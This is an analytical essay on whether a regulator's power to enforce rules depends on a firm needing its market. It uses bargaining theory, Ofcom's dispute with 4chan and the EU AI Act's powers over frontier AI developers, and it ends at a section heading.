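# Does a regulator's power to enforce depend on the regulated firm needing its market? The question in general and for frontier AI

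## The question and the background it needs

Enforcement power is a regulator's ability to make a particular firm do what a rule requires. A common explanation is that firms obey because they want to keep selling, so a regulator that can close a large market can make a bigger threat than one with a small market. In artificial intelligence (AI), a few mostly American companies supply models that other countries want, and governments have had very uneven success with the same company. The European Commission, the EU's executive, spent months of 2026 asking Anthropic for access to its model Mythos, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing it only in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). On 12 June, one letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers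 worldwide, which the company announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This comparison is rough, since the Commission was making a request and its legal powers over such models began only in August.

The market explanation has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a regulator can enforce its rules only against firms that need its market, whatever the statute allows. In the weak version, the regulator's power to enforce grows with what the firm would lose by leaving the market, and shrinks with what the country's government, public bodies, businesses and users would lose if the firm left.

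One clear case of a firm that obeys without needing the market, perhaps because its bank accounts or managers are in the country, can refute the strong version. Only a pattern across many cases can be evidence for or against the weak version. People also tend to forget the second half of the weak version. A country may hesitate to close a market that a firm badly wants, because a ban would deprive its own hospitals or banks of something they cannot replace.

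Policy writers often worry that firms will leave a small market rather than comply with its rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, says developers might leave the UK if they faced a requirement they do not already meet, and treats the EU's larger market as a more likely source of worldwide standards. The prediction that developers might leave needs checking against what firms have done.

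### The right to make a rule and the ability to enforce it

International law leaves states wide freedom to apply their rules to conduct abroad, particularly when it affects their own territory. They have much less freedom to act abroad, and a government may not send inspectors, bailiffs or police across a border without the other state's permission. Lawyers call the power to make a rule "jurisdiction to prescribe" and the power to act on it "jurisdiction to enforce". A government can therefore have a sound legal claim to regulate a foreign firm but no practical way to make it obey. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a domestic AI regulator has direct authority over the deployers, users and licensees inside its territory and none outside it.

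Britain's Online Safety Act is a well-documented example. The Act covers any company that provides an online service to people in the UK, wherever it has its offices. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company that breaks the Act up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026). The American message board 4chan refused to pay fines totalling £520,000, most of it for failing to introduce age checks to keep children from pornography, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*.

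4chan sued Ofcom in a US federal court and stated that it had no presence, infrastructure or operations abroad. The court observed that this "likely means enforcing any judgment in the United States", a remark that 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), quotes in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. American courts generally do not enforce foreign tax and penal judgments, a practice lawyers call the "public law taboo". Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* lists the exceptions, including some legal-assistance treaties that provide for the enforcement of fines. The court's remark was an aside, not a ruling, and Byrne is not a neutral source. But Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, made a similar point to a parliamentary committee in October 2026, saying that if foreign courts obstruct it, Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it cannot recover the money.

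By then companies had paid two of eleven fines under the Act, according to a news report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Four of the offending sites had blocked British users and three were running unchanged. (Ofcom had counted 16 fines against six companies when it announced the largest 4chan penalty, so the news report must have counted differently.) A site that blocks British users without paying its fine has still stopped breaking the rule in Britain. Griffiths (2026), writing to a House of Lords committee as Ofcom's director for online safety, treats such blocking as one way to comply. The firm's departure may be good enough when a rule is meant to keep children away from a website, but it is a poor result for a government that wants the product to remain available under the rule.

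Meta, X and TikTok also resisted Ofcom. They went to court to challenge its demands for data on their content moderation and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. The contrast with 4chan fits two explanations equally well. One is the strong version, since the big platforms want their British users and the advertising that comes with them. The other is that enforcement depends on property within reach of a British court, since the biggest technology companies tend to have assets in the UK, as Ofcom notes, and 4chan says it has none. Separating the two explanations requires evidence from firms with many customers in a country but no assets there, or the reverse.

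### Influence abroad and purchasing power

Two other kinds of power are easily confused with enforcement power. One is influence on rules elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, and *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes two ways it happens. Other governments use EU law as a template, or companies adopt the EU standard everywhere because the same product then satisfies other markets too.

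Enforcement can succeed without any such spread. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report a dispute over whether compliance in Europe changes what providers do elsewhere. One side argues that AI compliance is divisible because the trained model stays the same across markets and only the paperwork changes, so a provider can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. The other side argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market costs so much that the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it. If the first side is right, the Commission could secure full compliance in Europe without changing what providers do in a country such as Brazil.

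Rules can also spread without legal force. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

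A government's purchasing power can also be confused with its power to regulate. A government that buys software can write conditions into the contract and can switch to another supplier. Those conditions bind a supplier that wants the contract, whereas a regulator's rule is supposed to bind every firm that sells to anyone in the country, including firms that would never bid for public work. A large public buyer may well win more concessions from a company than a regulator could, but those concessions are part of a bargain and don't show whether the government could have made the company obey a rule it had not agreed to.

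### The ordinary sanctions

Regulators in most industries use the same few sanctions. Each depends on something different, so a regulator may have what it needs for one but not for another.

| Sanction | What the regulator does | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Information order | Demands documents, answers or access to a product | Someone to serve with the order, a penalty for silence, and staff who can judge the answers |
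| Fine | Orders the firm to pay | Assets within reach of its own courts, or a foreign court willing to help |
| Product restriction | Orders the firm to change, limit or withdraw a product | A firm that wants to go on selling, or local sellers under the regulator's authority, and a way to check the result |
| Exclusion | Closes the market to the firm | Local intermediaries able to cut the firm off, and a public that can manage without it |
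| Criminal liability | Prosecutes the firm or its managers | A defendant within the territory, or a state that will extradite |

Regulators usually issue information orders early, because they can seldom prove that a product breaks a rule without knowing what it does. A firm with something to hide will accept a small penalty for withholding information to avoid a large one for the underlying breach. Legislators therefore punish withholding separately. Under the EU's AI rules, a provider risks a fine for refusing information or blocking an evaluation, as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

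Whether a fine is easy or nearly impossible to collect depends on where the company's money is. If a company has property in the UK, Ofcom can ask a British court to confirm the fine as a debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the property. If the company has none, Ofcom must look for people and assets abroad and persuade a court there to recognise the British judgment. Ofcom says some services have deliberately arranged their corporate structure to avoid this. A larger fine does not make collection easier. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data it held on Italians. Three years later the company had neither paid the fine nor deleted the data, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

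Exclusion avoids the problem of collecting money abroad, because the regulator acts on companies at home. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet service providers block a site in the UK, though neither Ofcom nor the court can shut the site down globally. Ofcom cannot seek a block over an unpaid fine alone. Griffiths suggested that Parliament change this, so that a site which does not pay could lose its British income or its British audience. Sites would then have to pay fines that Ofcom cannot otherwise collect if they were to stay in the British market. This would work only on sites whose owners want to stay, so it is a small-scale example of the strong version of the claim.

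Regulators can threaten managers with personal liability when fines on the company don't work. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30 million, it said that earlier fines from other authorities had not changed the company's conduct and that it wanted to hold the chief executive personally liable, Biometric Update reported. This threat has force if the manager lives in the country, travels there or fears extradition, and the company's sales there hardly matter.

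### Frontier AI developers and how they deliver their models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of December 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) also count SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, as a frontier developer. All four companies are American. The other main group is in China and includes companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere also train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the frontier, which they define using a 2025 Californian law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training.

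A state can require a permit for sales on its own territory and tax those sales, so their claim that every other country has to govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax" is slightly overstated. But it cannot supervise the training of those models, which is when the developer determines what they can do.

Hosted access is one of two ways developers deliver models, and the usual one for the strongest American models. The model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay on computers that the provider owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. The provider can cut off a customer at any moment, but it may not be able to cut off only a particular group. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an order about foreign persons ended everybody's access to two Anthropic models because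 the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run a copy. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a regulator can at most order companies on its own territory to stop offering them. Chinese companies now lead in releasing open-weight models, and theirs give other countries a partial substitute for American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts in a British and American government test, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen quite the same gap.

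Access to compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, determines who can build a substitute. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and building the most advanced systems costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before. A country with little compute can easily write rules for frontier models, but replacing a model whose provider has left is much harder, and even a downloaded model needs machines to run on.

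The EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises those companies. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described these powers shortly before they took effect. On the day they did, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

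That is fair as a statement about legal authority, but the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that enforcement will match it in practice. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his view, enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and countries without such developers would do better to regulate how organisations deploy the models. A bank or hospital that uses a model has its offices and money in the country, so the regulator can apply every sanction in the table to it.

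## How bargaining theory measures power between a regulator and a firm

### Power as the other side's dependence

The weak version of the claim rests on the old idea that one party's power over another comes from what the other would lose if their relationship ended. The economist Albert Hirschman applied this idea to trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to explain how Germany had gained influence over the small countries of south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Any government can stop trade with another country, and the threat to do so is powerful if the other country would lose a lot and could not easily find new customers. Germany bought a large share of those countries' exports, while each of them supplied only a small share of its imports, so ending trade would have hurt them far more than Germany.

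Hirschman thought a government could gain this power without planning to. In a passage that the political scientist Wagner quotes in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), he notes that Germany turned to the region before Hitler took power, because it was a debtor with a weak currency and the countries there were in a similar position. Germany's power over them was a by-product of ordinary trade between a big country and small ones.

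The sociologist Emerson generalized the idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that power belongs to a relationship, so calling someone powerful means nothing unless you say over whom. By his definition, your dependence on me rises with how much you care about something I can provide and falls with how easily you can get it elsewhere. My power over you equals your dependence on me. He measured power by how much resistance it could overcome. For a regulator, that is the most costly rule it could get a particular firm to obey.

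Each side usually depends on the other to some extent, so each has some power over the other. Emerson called the difference between the two a power advantage, and he insisted that both sides still have power when they depend on each other equally. For example, if a hospital system has only one supplier of a vital drug and is that supplier's one big customer, each can demand a great deal of the other.

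He also worked out that the weaker side can restore the balance in exactly four ways. It can care less about what the stronger side offers, find another source for it, make the stronger side want more of what the weaker side offers, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives, typically by joining forces with others. Getting used to a demand does not restore the balance. A firm that finds a cheaper way to meet a rule is hurt less by obeying it, but still depends on the market as much as before.

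The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is the harm a change does before anyone has had time to adjust, and vulnerability is the harm that remains afterwards. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to a price rise, but the one that can switch to its own wells is less vulnerable. Crescenzi's *Economic Exit, Interdependence, and Conflict* (2003) gives the example of President Carter's threat of a grain embargo against the Soviet Union, which had little force because the Soviet Union could buy grain elsewhere.

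A firm's sales in a country measure at best its sensitivity to losing that market, so they don't prove that it needs the market. Its vulnerability depends on what it could do with its staff and equipment after leaving. The country's vulnerability likewise depends on what it could do without the firm. A hospital might be in serious trouble a week after losing a piece of software but have a tolerable replacement a year later, so the regulator's position depends partly on how much warning everyone has had.

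### How two sides divide a gain

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 to the problem of how two parties will share something they can only produce together. Each has a fallback, meaning what it gets if they fail to agree. In the simplest case, where both value money in the same way and are equally patient, each receives its fallback plus half of whatever the agreement adds:

share = f + ½ (T − f − g)

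Here T is the total to be shared, f is the party's own fallback and g is the other party's. If the total is 10 and both fallbacks are zero, each gets 5. If one party's fallback rises to 4, its share rises to 7, because it gets its 4 and half of the remaining 6.

Under this formula, a better fallback gets a party a better deal, even if the fallback is worse than the deal. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that economists had often applied the formula naively, by treating what a party could get elsewhere as its fallback. They analysed bargaining as a series of moves and concluded that an outside option doesn't affect the deal unless the party would take it. Someone who expects 5 from a deal and could get 4 elsewhere will not walk out, and the other side knows this, so the share stays at 5. If the outside offer is 7, the other side has to match it but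 not exceed it. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one.

The fallback in the Nash formula is what each side receives while the dispute continues, so a firm that would still be better off staying should gain nothing by pointing out that it could leave. If the firm can keep selling an unchanged product during three years of litigation, it is in no hurry to settle. A regulator that can suspend sales until the case is over is in a much stronger bargaining position, even though the market is the same size.

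### A model of one firm and one regulator

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes regulation as a game in steps. A government makes a rule, and the company complies, withdraws, or evades the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving local customers. If the company evades the rule, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules. In a simple version of this game, whether a threat to close the market will work can be tested with six quantities, each an amount of money per year or something valued in those terms.

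| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The firm's profit from the market |
| C | The firm's cost of complying with the rule |
| X | What the firm could earn by using the freed capacity elsewhere |
| A | Other assets or supplies that the regulator can take from the firm or deny it |
| D | What the regulator's side would lose without the product, after finding the best substitute |
| B | The benefit to the regulator of ending the violation and keeping a reputation for enforcing |

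A firm that complies earns V − C. A firm that leaves earns X and loses A. It therefore does better by complying as long as V − C is greater than X − A, which is the same as:

C < V − X + A

The right-hand side is the firm's stake. It is also Emerson's measure of power, since it equals the cost of the most expensive rule the firm would obey rather than leave the market.

X is close to zero for ordinary software. A company that stops selling a program in one country gains no extra copies to sell in another, because it could already make as many as it liked. X is larger when the firm is short of capacity. If it leaves a market, a drug maker with one factory and a waiting list can ship those doses to other buyers, and an AI company with too few chips can use the freed chips to serve other customers. Crescenzi similarly argues that a country's exit costs depend on how easily it can put its resources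 to another use and how many other partners the market offers.

A covers everything the regulator controls other than access to customers. Lancieri and colleagues point out that a large physical asset in a country exposes its owner to that state's police powers, and that companies selling digital products can often avoid this by supplying them from abroad. A government may also control something the firm has to buy or borrow, such as finance. Hirschman had little reason to consider finance, because international capital markets were inactive when he wrote. The United States has since exploited Russia's dependence on those markets, according to a column on interest.co.nz. A includes only what the regulator could take or deny in practice. For example, the law may not let it seize a factory just because the owner has stopped selling to the public.

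Hopmann's *Asymmetrical bargaining in the conference on security and cooperation in Europe* makes a similar distinction in diplomacy between inequality in what each side would lose by failing to agree and inequality in their resources for applying pressure. The strong version of the claim is, in effect, that A is always too small to matter. If A can be large, a regulator can enforce a rule on a firm that would lose nothing by giving up its customers.

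Most firms facing an unwelcome rule would rather neither comply nor leave. They would like to stay, ignore the rule and keep the whole of V. The regulator threatens exclusion to rule this out, but carrying out the threat deprives its own side of the product. It has a reason to go through with it only if:

D < B

A threat of exclusion produces compliance only when both inequalities hold. If the regulator would carry out the threat but the rule costs more than the firm's stake, the firm leaves. If D is greater than B, the regulator would not carry out the threat, and a firm that knows this can stay and break the rule, however badly it wants the market. It might offer a partial concession to end the dispute, and the regulator would have little choice but to accept.

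### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a firm makes a profit of 6 a year in a country, and the regulator is considering a rule that would cost the firm 2 a year.

| Situation | V | X | A | Highest compliance cost the firm will bear | Response to a rule costing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The freed capacity has no other use | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Complies |
| The freed capacity could earn 5 elsewhere | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Leaves |
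| As above, and the regulator can take or deny something worth 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Complies |

The firm's local profit is the same in every row, so nobody could predict its response from its accounts for that country alone. The last column also assumes that the firm believes the threat. Suppose B is 4. If the country's loss without the product, D, is only 1, the regulator will carry out the threat and the table is right. If D is 9, the regulator won't carry it out, and the firm ignores the rule in all three situations. If a rival then released a decent substitute, D might fall from 9 to 3, and the threat would become believable even though nothing about the firm had changed.

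The same limit applies to fines. A firm will pay to stay in a market only up to what staying is worth, which is 1 a year for the firm that could earn 5 elsewhere. If the regulator charges it 3 a year, it will leave, and if it has no property in the country, the regulator will collect nothing. The firm will weigh a single fine against all the years of business it expects. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a stake of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today, so the firm would pay a single fine of 3 to stay, provided that compliance then cost it little, but would leave if the fine were 12.

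When a law sets the maximum fine as a share of worldwide revenue, the fine is largest, relative to what the firm has at stake in the market, for the firms that can most easily leave. Under Ofcom's 10 per cent limit, a company that earns 4 per cent of its revenue in Britain could owe two and a half years of British revenue, while one that earns half its revenue there could owe about ten weeks of it. The fine can still work against firms that could easily leave if they have enough property within the regulator's reach, because leaving would not protect that property.

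### Does dependence produce concessions at all?

Wagner disputed the inference from dependence to influence. He argued that when two countries trade, the less dependent one has already used its stronger position to bargain for a better share of the gain. Suppose they share a gain of 10 and the weaker country gets 3. The stronger one now threatens to end the trade unless it also receives a political favour that would leave the weaker country worse off by 1. But it could have made the same threat when they were settling the terms, so the weaker country's share of 3 already reflects it. To get the favour, the stronger country will have to offer better terms worth at least 1, and it will do so only if it values the favour more than what it gives up. Whether such an exchange is possible therefore depends on how each side values the favour and the better terms, not on which side needs the trade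 more.

The argument's only assumption about the original bargain is that it left no way to make one side better off without hurting the other. Wagner adds that if a large state already sets its tariffs to gain as much as possible from its trade, it has no political influence left to get from that trade.

Regulators have seldom bargained over the terms of entry, which is the most direct reply to Wagner's objection. A foreign company can usually start selling without negotiating a price for access, and it pays only ordinary taxes on its profit. The regulator therefore has leverage it has never used, and may first use it when it makes a new rule. Wagner's remark about tariffs supports this, since a state that has not charged all it could still has something to bargain with. His objection is much stronger where a government and a firm have already made a deal. If a ministry gave a company tax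 breaks for building a data centre, a later demand reopens that deal, and the company will probably ask for something in return.

In Crescenzi's model, a state can win a concession without any payment by threatening to end an economic relationship. If the target refuses the demand, the challenger must either end the relationship or back down and lose credibility. If the challenger ends it, the target can still give in or let the dispute escalate towards military conflict. The target concedes at the start when the costs of exit are more than it can bear. When only the challenger's costs are that high, the challenger never makes the demand.

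Crescenzi also concludes that a sufficiently dependent target will concede even if the challenger could not endure the break either. That is doubtful when the target can see the challenger's position. The target would then do better to refuse and wait for the challenger to back down, unless backing down would hurt the challenger more than going ahead with the break. The comparison of D with B accounts for this, because B includes the reputation a regulator would lose by backing down.

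Crescenzi's statistical tests supported the model: when exit was costly, low-level conflict between states was more common and serious conflict was rarer. That fits the idea that governments use economic threats in place of force, though disputes between states are weak evidence about disputes between a regulator and a company. Evidence from business gives less support to the simple theory. Gulati and Sytch (2007) tested Emerson's ideas on manufacturers and their suppliers, and found that being more dependent than the supplier had no effect on a manufacturer's performance. If the less dependent side always used its advantage to get better terms, the more dependent manufacturers should have done worse.

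### Bluffing, delay and precedent

The two inequalities describe a world in which each side knows the other's figures. In reality the firm knows C and X better than the regulator does, and has every reason to exaggerate both. The regulator has a better idea of how much disruption its ministers would tolerate. Let q be the firm's estimate of the probability that the regulator will carry out its threat. If the firm refuses, it expects to keep V with probability 1 − q and to be left with X − A with probability q. Complying is then the better choice if:

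C < q (V − X + A)

A firm with a stake of 6 in a market that sees a one-in-six chance of exclusion will accept compliance costs of at most 1. A small country where the firm's stake is only 2 could get twice as much compliance if the firm were certain the country would exclude it. A big market therefore gives a regulator little power if firms don't believe the regulator's threats.

Getting caught bluffing hurts either side. A leader who is caught looks incompetent at home, and foreign governments begin to suspect other bluffs. Crescenzi's model includes these effects, which political scientists call audience costs. A company that announces its departure and then stays will likewise be suspected of bluffing the next time it objects to a rule.

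Under uncertainty, having an alternative can also hurt a bargainer. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren analyses a seller who doesn't know whether the buyer values the goods highly. A buyer who values them little can show this by answering slowly. If the seller can break off and sell on the open market, slow answers become a less useful signal, buyers who would have paid well no longer accept at once, and the seller can end up worse off. This result covers one kind of sale, but it is a reason not to assume that a better alternative, meaning a larger X, always helps the firm.

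Bargaining power depends on patience as well as need. Wagner concedes that the party that needs the agreement less may still be in more of a hurry. A minister who wants a result before an election, for example, may settle for less than D and B would suggest. Firms often gain by waiting. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) discusses earlier work by Langbein and Kerwin on firms that negotiate with regulators over compliance. Such a firm can rationally hold out even when it would gain more from complying than it would spend, because negotiation at least postpones the expense and may reduce it. Delay stops benefiting the firm once the penalty grows with each refusal.

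A regulator and a large firm usually expect to deal with each other for years, which gives both a reason to behave well now. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to cheat but both do better if neither does. Scholz found that a regulator often does best by cooperating until the firm cheats, then punishing it promptly and forgiving it as soon as it complies. The threat of punishment deters the firm more than a single year's loss would, because the firm also risks losing an easier relationship with the regulator in future.

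A firm may refuse a demand that would cost it little if it expects other regulators to make similar demands. Suppose the firm in the worked example that would bear a cost of up to 3 faces a rule that costs it only 1. If it believes that complying would lead five other countries to impose similar rules costing 0.5 each, the total cost is 3.5 and it will leave. If the firm already meets the same requirement elsewhere, the cost of complying, C, is close to zero, so it has little reason to leave.

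Wagner doubted that adding more parties would make the theory of unequal dependence hold. The little existing theory suggested that unequal dependence would matter even less among many states, because each would have other partners and possible allies. For a regulator, the important outsiders are rival suppliers, which reduce D, and governments willing to take the firm's side.

### Sanctions too drastic to use

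Ayres and Braithwaite encountered the problem of empty threats while studying ordinary regulators, such as mine inspectors and broadcasting authorities. They found that many agencies have only one effective power, the power to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that an agency can do it only for an extraordinary offence, so its demand to "cooperate or else" has little credibility. A very strict law can therefore produce very little regulation. They compare this with criminal justice, where juries that think death too harsh a sentence for rape will not convict, and many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers who would face mandatory prison.

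D depends on the sanction. Closing the market might cost the country 9, but a warning letter costs it almost nothing and a fine not much more. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend an "enforcement pyramid", in which the regulator begins with persuasion and moves up through warnings, civil penalties and prosecution to a temporary shutdown, and finally to the loss of the licence. Each step has to be one that the public would accept for the offence. B rises once a firm has defied several milder sanctions, because more people will think it deserves to be shut out and the regulator will look weaker if it stops.

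They also argue that a terrible final sanction helps even if the regulator never uses it, because it keeps most disputes at the level of persuasion. The evidence is suggestive. A study of ninety-six Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them or prosecuted anyone. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, for instance, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licences, yet commentators described the tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". This record could mean that firms obeyed so readily that force was unnecessary, or that the powers were too drastic to use. By the study's own account, its data could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals.

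Two later works identify limits to the pyramid of sanctions. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, an article on when force backfires, rejects the rarely used big gun as a general theory of social action, citing evidence that nonviolent resistance to regimes succeeds twice as often as armed struggle. That evidence has little to do with fines and licences. More relevant here, Braithwaite notes in *Responsive regulation* that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. He went on to propose that they escalate by bringing in networks of other actors.

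A government can also try to make a drastic threat believable by taking away its own choice. Ayres and Braithwaite liken mandatory punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat. If the law requires exclusion after a third violation, the official in charge no longer compares D with B. But the legislature can still make that comparison, and a firm whose product the country cannot do without may expect it to change the law before the exclusion takes effect.

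D is also hard to measure because governments do not add up losses as an economist would. Wagner observes that domestic producers can lead a government to value trade less than the market does, and a government with a struggling national champion may be happy to exclude its foreign rival. Conversely, when consumers face a sudden interruption in supply, as with oil, the foreign supplier may have more bargaining power than its market position implies, especially if the government has to ration what is left.

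### Firms that obey for other reasons

The model assumes that a firm is a single actor concerned only with profit. Ayres and Braithwaite agree that some companies obey the law only when it is profitable, but they hold that most comply most of the time simply because it is the law. They rely on Braithwaite's fieldwork with drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, and on his interviews with executives whose companies had been through public scandals. Few of these scandals had seriously hurt profits, yet the executives cared deeply about the scandals and valued a good reputation for its own sake. Executives have an obvious motive to describe themselves this way, and Ayres and Braithwaite grant that some of what they said was insincere. Still, people who admitted to widespread lawbreaking in their own industry also said that they took legal obligations seriously.

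Companies are also divided internally. Braithwaite watched mine safety directors take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it. They wanted the inspector to insist on the repair so that the company would pay for it. A threat too weak to persuade the board on its own can succeed when some managers already want to comply.

The claim that a regulator's power depends on the firm needing its market is hard to test against real cases, because a firm that obeys an inexpensive rule in a large market behaves the same way whether it is protecting its profits or just obeying the law. The informative cases are those where compliance was expensive and the firm openly resisted.

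## When access to a market gives a regulator power

Scholars have studied market access mainly through the European Union, which has little military power but hundreds of millions of fairly rich consumers. Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels Effect is the most detailed account of how those consumers give the EU power over foreign companies. Her *Exporting Standards* (2014) sets out five conditions a government must meet before its rules spread through markets alone, without treaties or threats against other states. Most of these conditions also bear on whether a firm will obey a rule.

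### Bradford's five conditions

A large market is the first condition. Bradford compares the market's size (V in the model above) with each exporter's alternatives (X), and also considers the exporter's cost of adapting its product (C). A government has more power over an exporter that makes a large share of its sales there, and less over one that could sell more at home or in third countries. An EU directive on scrapped cars, which regulates recyclable parts and toxic metals, changed what Korean and Japanese carmakers did because they sold many cars in Europe. It had little effect on American manufacturers, which exported almost none there.

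A government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning expert staff, money and the legal power to punish firms, above all by excluding them from its market. Bradford used this to explain why the fast-growing economies of Asia were not yet setting global standards. Capacity also varies by subject. The EU's member states have kept control of corporate taxation, so the Commission cannot use the single market to set tax rates, however much companies want to sell there.

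The next condition is that the regulator prefers strict rules. A product that meets the strictest standard is usually legal everywhere, so a firm that wants a single design will choose that standard. A lenient rule therefore has no effect abroad. Until the 1980s the United States had the stricter consumer and environmental rules, and European firms adapted to them. The positions then reversed. This condition has little to do with enforcement power, since a regulator can also enforce a lenient rule.

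The fourth condition is that the target of regulation cannot move away, which Bradford calls being "inelastic". European consumers stay in Europe, so a company must either meet European rules or give those customers up. Capital moves much more easily. If the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could do the same business in another financial centre. Similarly, a shipping company can register its ships under another flag. Scholars still debate whether America's strict Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 raised standards of corporate governance worldwide or just drove foreign listings away from American stock exchanges. An AI developer can move the training of a model to another country but cannot move its European customers, so a rule about models sold in Europe is harder to escape than a rule about training done there.

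Last, the firm must find it impossible or too expensive to have different products or practices for different regions, which Bradford calls "non-divisibility". The obstacle is sometimes legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the merger could not go ahead anywhere, although the American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle can also be technical, as when Google had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe. Often it is cost. Dow Chemical, for example, made all its production meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the goods. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) adds reputation, since some firms that could offer customers elsewhere less protection do not want to be seen doing so.

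When a firm can easily divide its business by region, it follows the European rule only in Europe. Film distributors, for example, gave DVDs regional codes so that they could set different prices and release dates in different regions. An employer can likewise follow European rules on working hours in Europe and other rules elsewhere. Bradford explicitly says that in such cases the EU gets compliance but not a global standard.

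### What market size leaves open

None of the five conditions measures what the regulator's side would lose if the firm left (D in the model). Bradford assumes that firms rarely leave and does not ask whether the EU could bear the loss if they did. This omission matters little for cosmetics or chemicals, where another supplier can usually replace the one that left, but it matters much more for a product with three or four good suppliers, all from the same country.

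The political scientist Daniel Drezner puts even more weight on market size. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007) that summarises his book *All Politics Is Global*, he argues that governments with large markets, at that time the United States and the EU, write the rules that others follow. Whether the two agree on a rule depends on "adjustment costs", by which he means the cost to groups at home of changing the law. Bradford uses similar words for an exporter's cost of changing its product. Farmers and biotechnology firms cannot easily go into another business, so they put their effort into politics. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, neither government could get the other to change its position, and other countries split between the American and European rules.

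Bradford disagrees that a dispute between two large markets will end in stalemate. She argues that when her conditions hold, the stricter rule wins in practice even if the governments never agree. Her evidence includes American farmers who grow only crops that the EU has approved, because keeping two kinds of grain separate all the way from field to ship is expensive. The two accounts are compatible. American law did not change, as Drezner says, but some American farmers changed their crops anyway. The EU did not need Washington's agreement to control what entered Europe.

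In *Market Power Europe*, Damro (2015) develops his 2012 framework, in which the EU's power rests on its market size, its institutions and the contest among its interest groups. He concludes from the research he reviews that a large market may be necessary for the EU to be a power but is not usually sufficient. He calls this a framework, not a causal theory, so it cannot show how far good institutions can make up for a small market. Its attention to interest groups is still useful. Bradford observes that European manufacturers often join environmentalists in wanting foreign rivals to meet EU standards, because they have to meet those standards themselves. European companies that build on a foreign product have the opposite interest, because they would lose that product if the EU shut out its supplier.

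### Three results of the same rule

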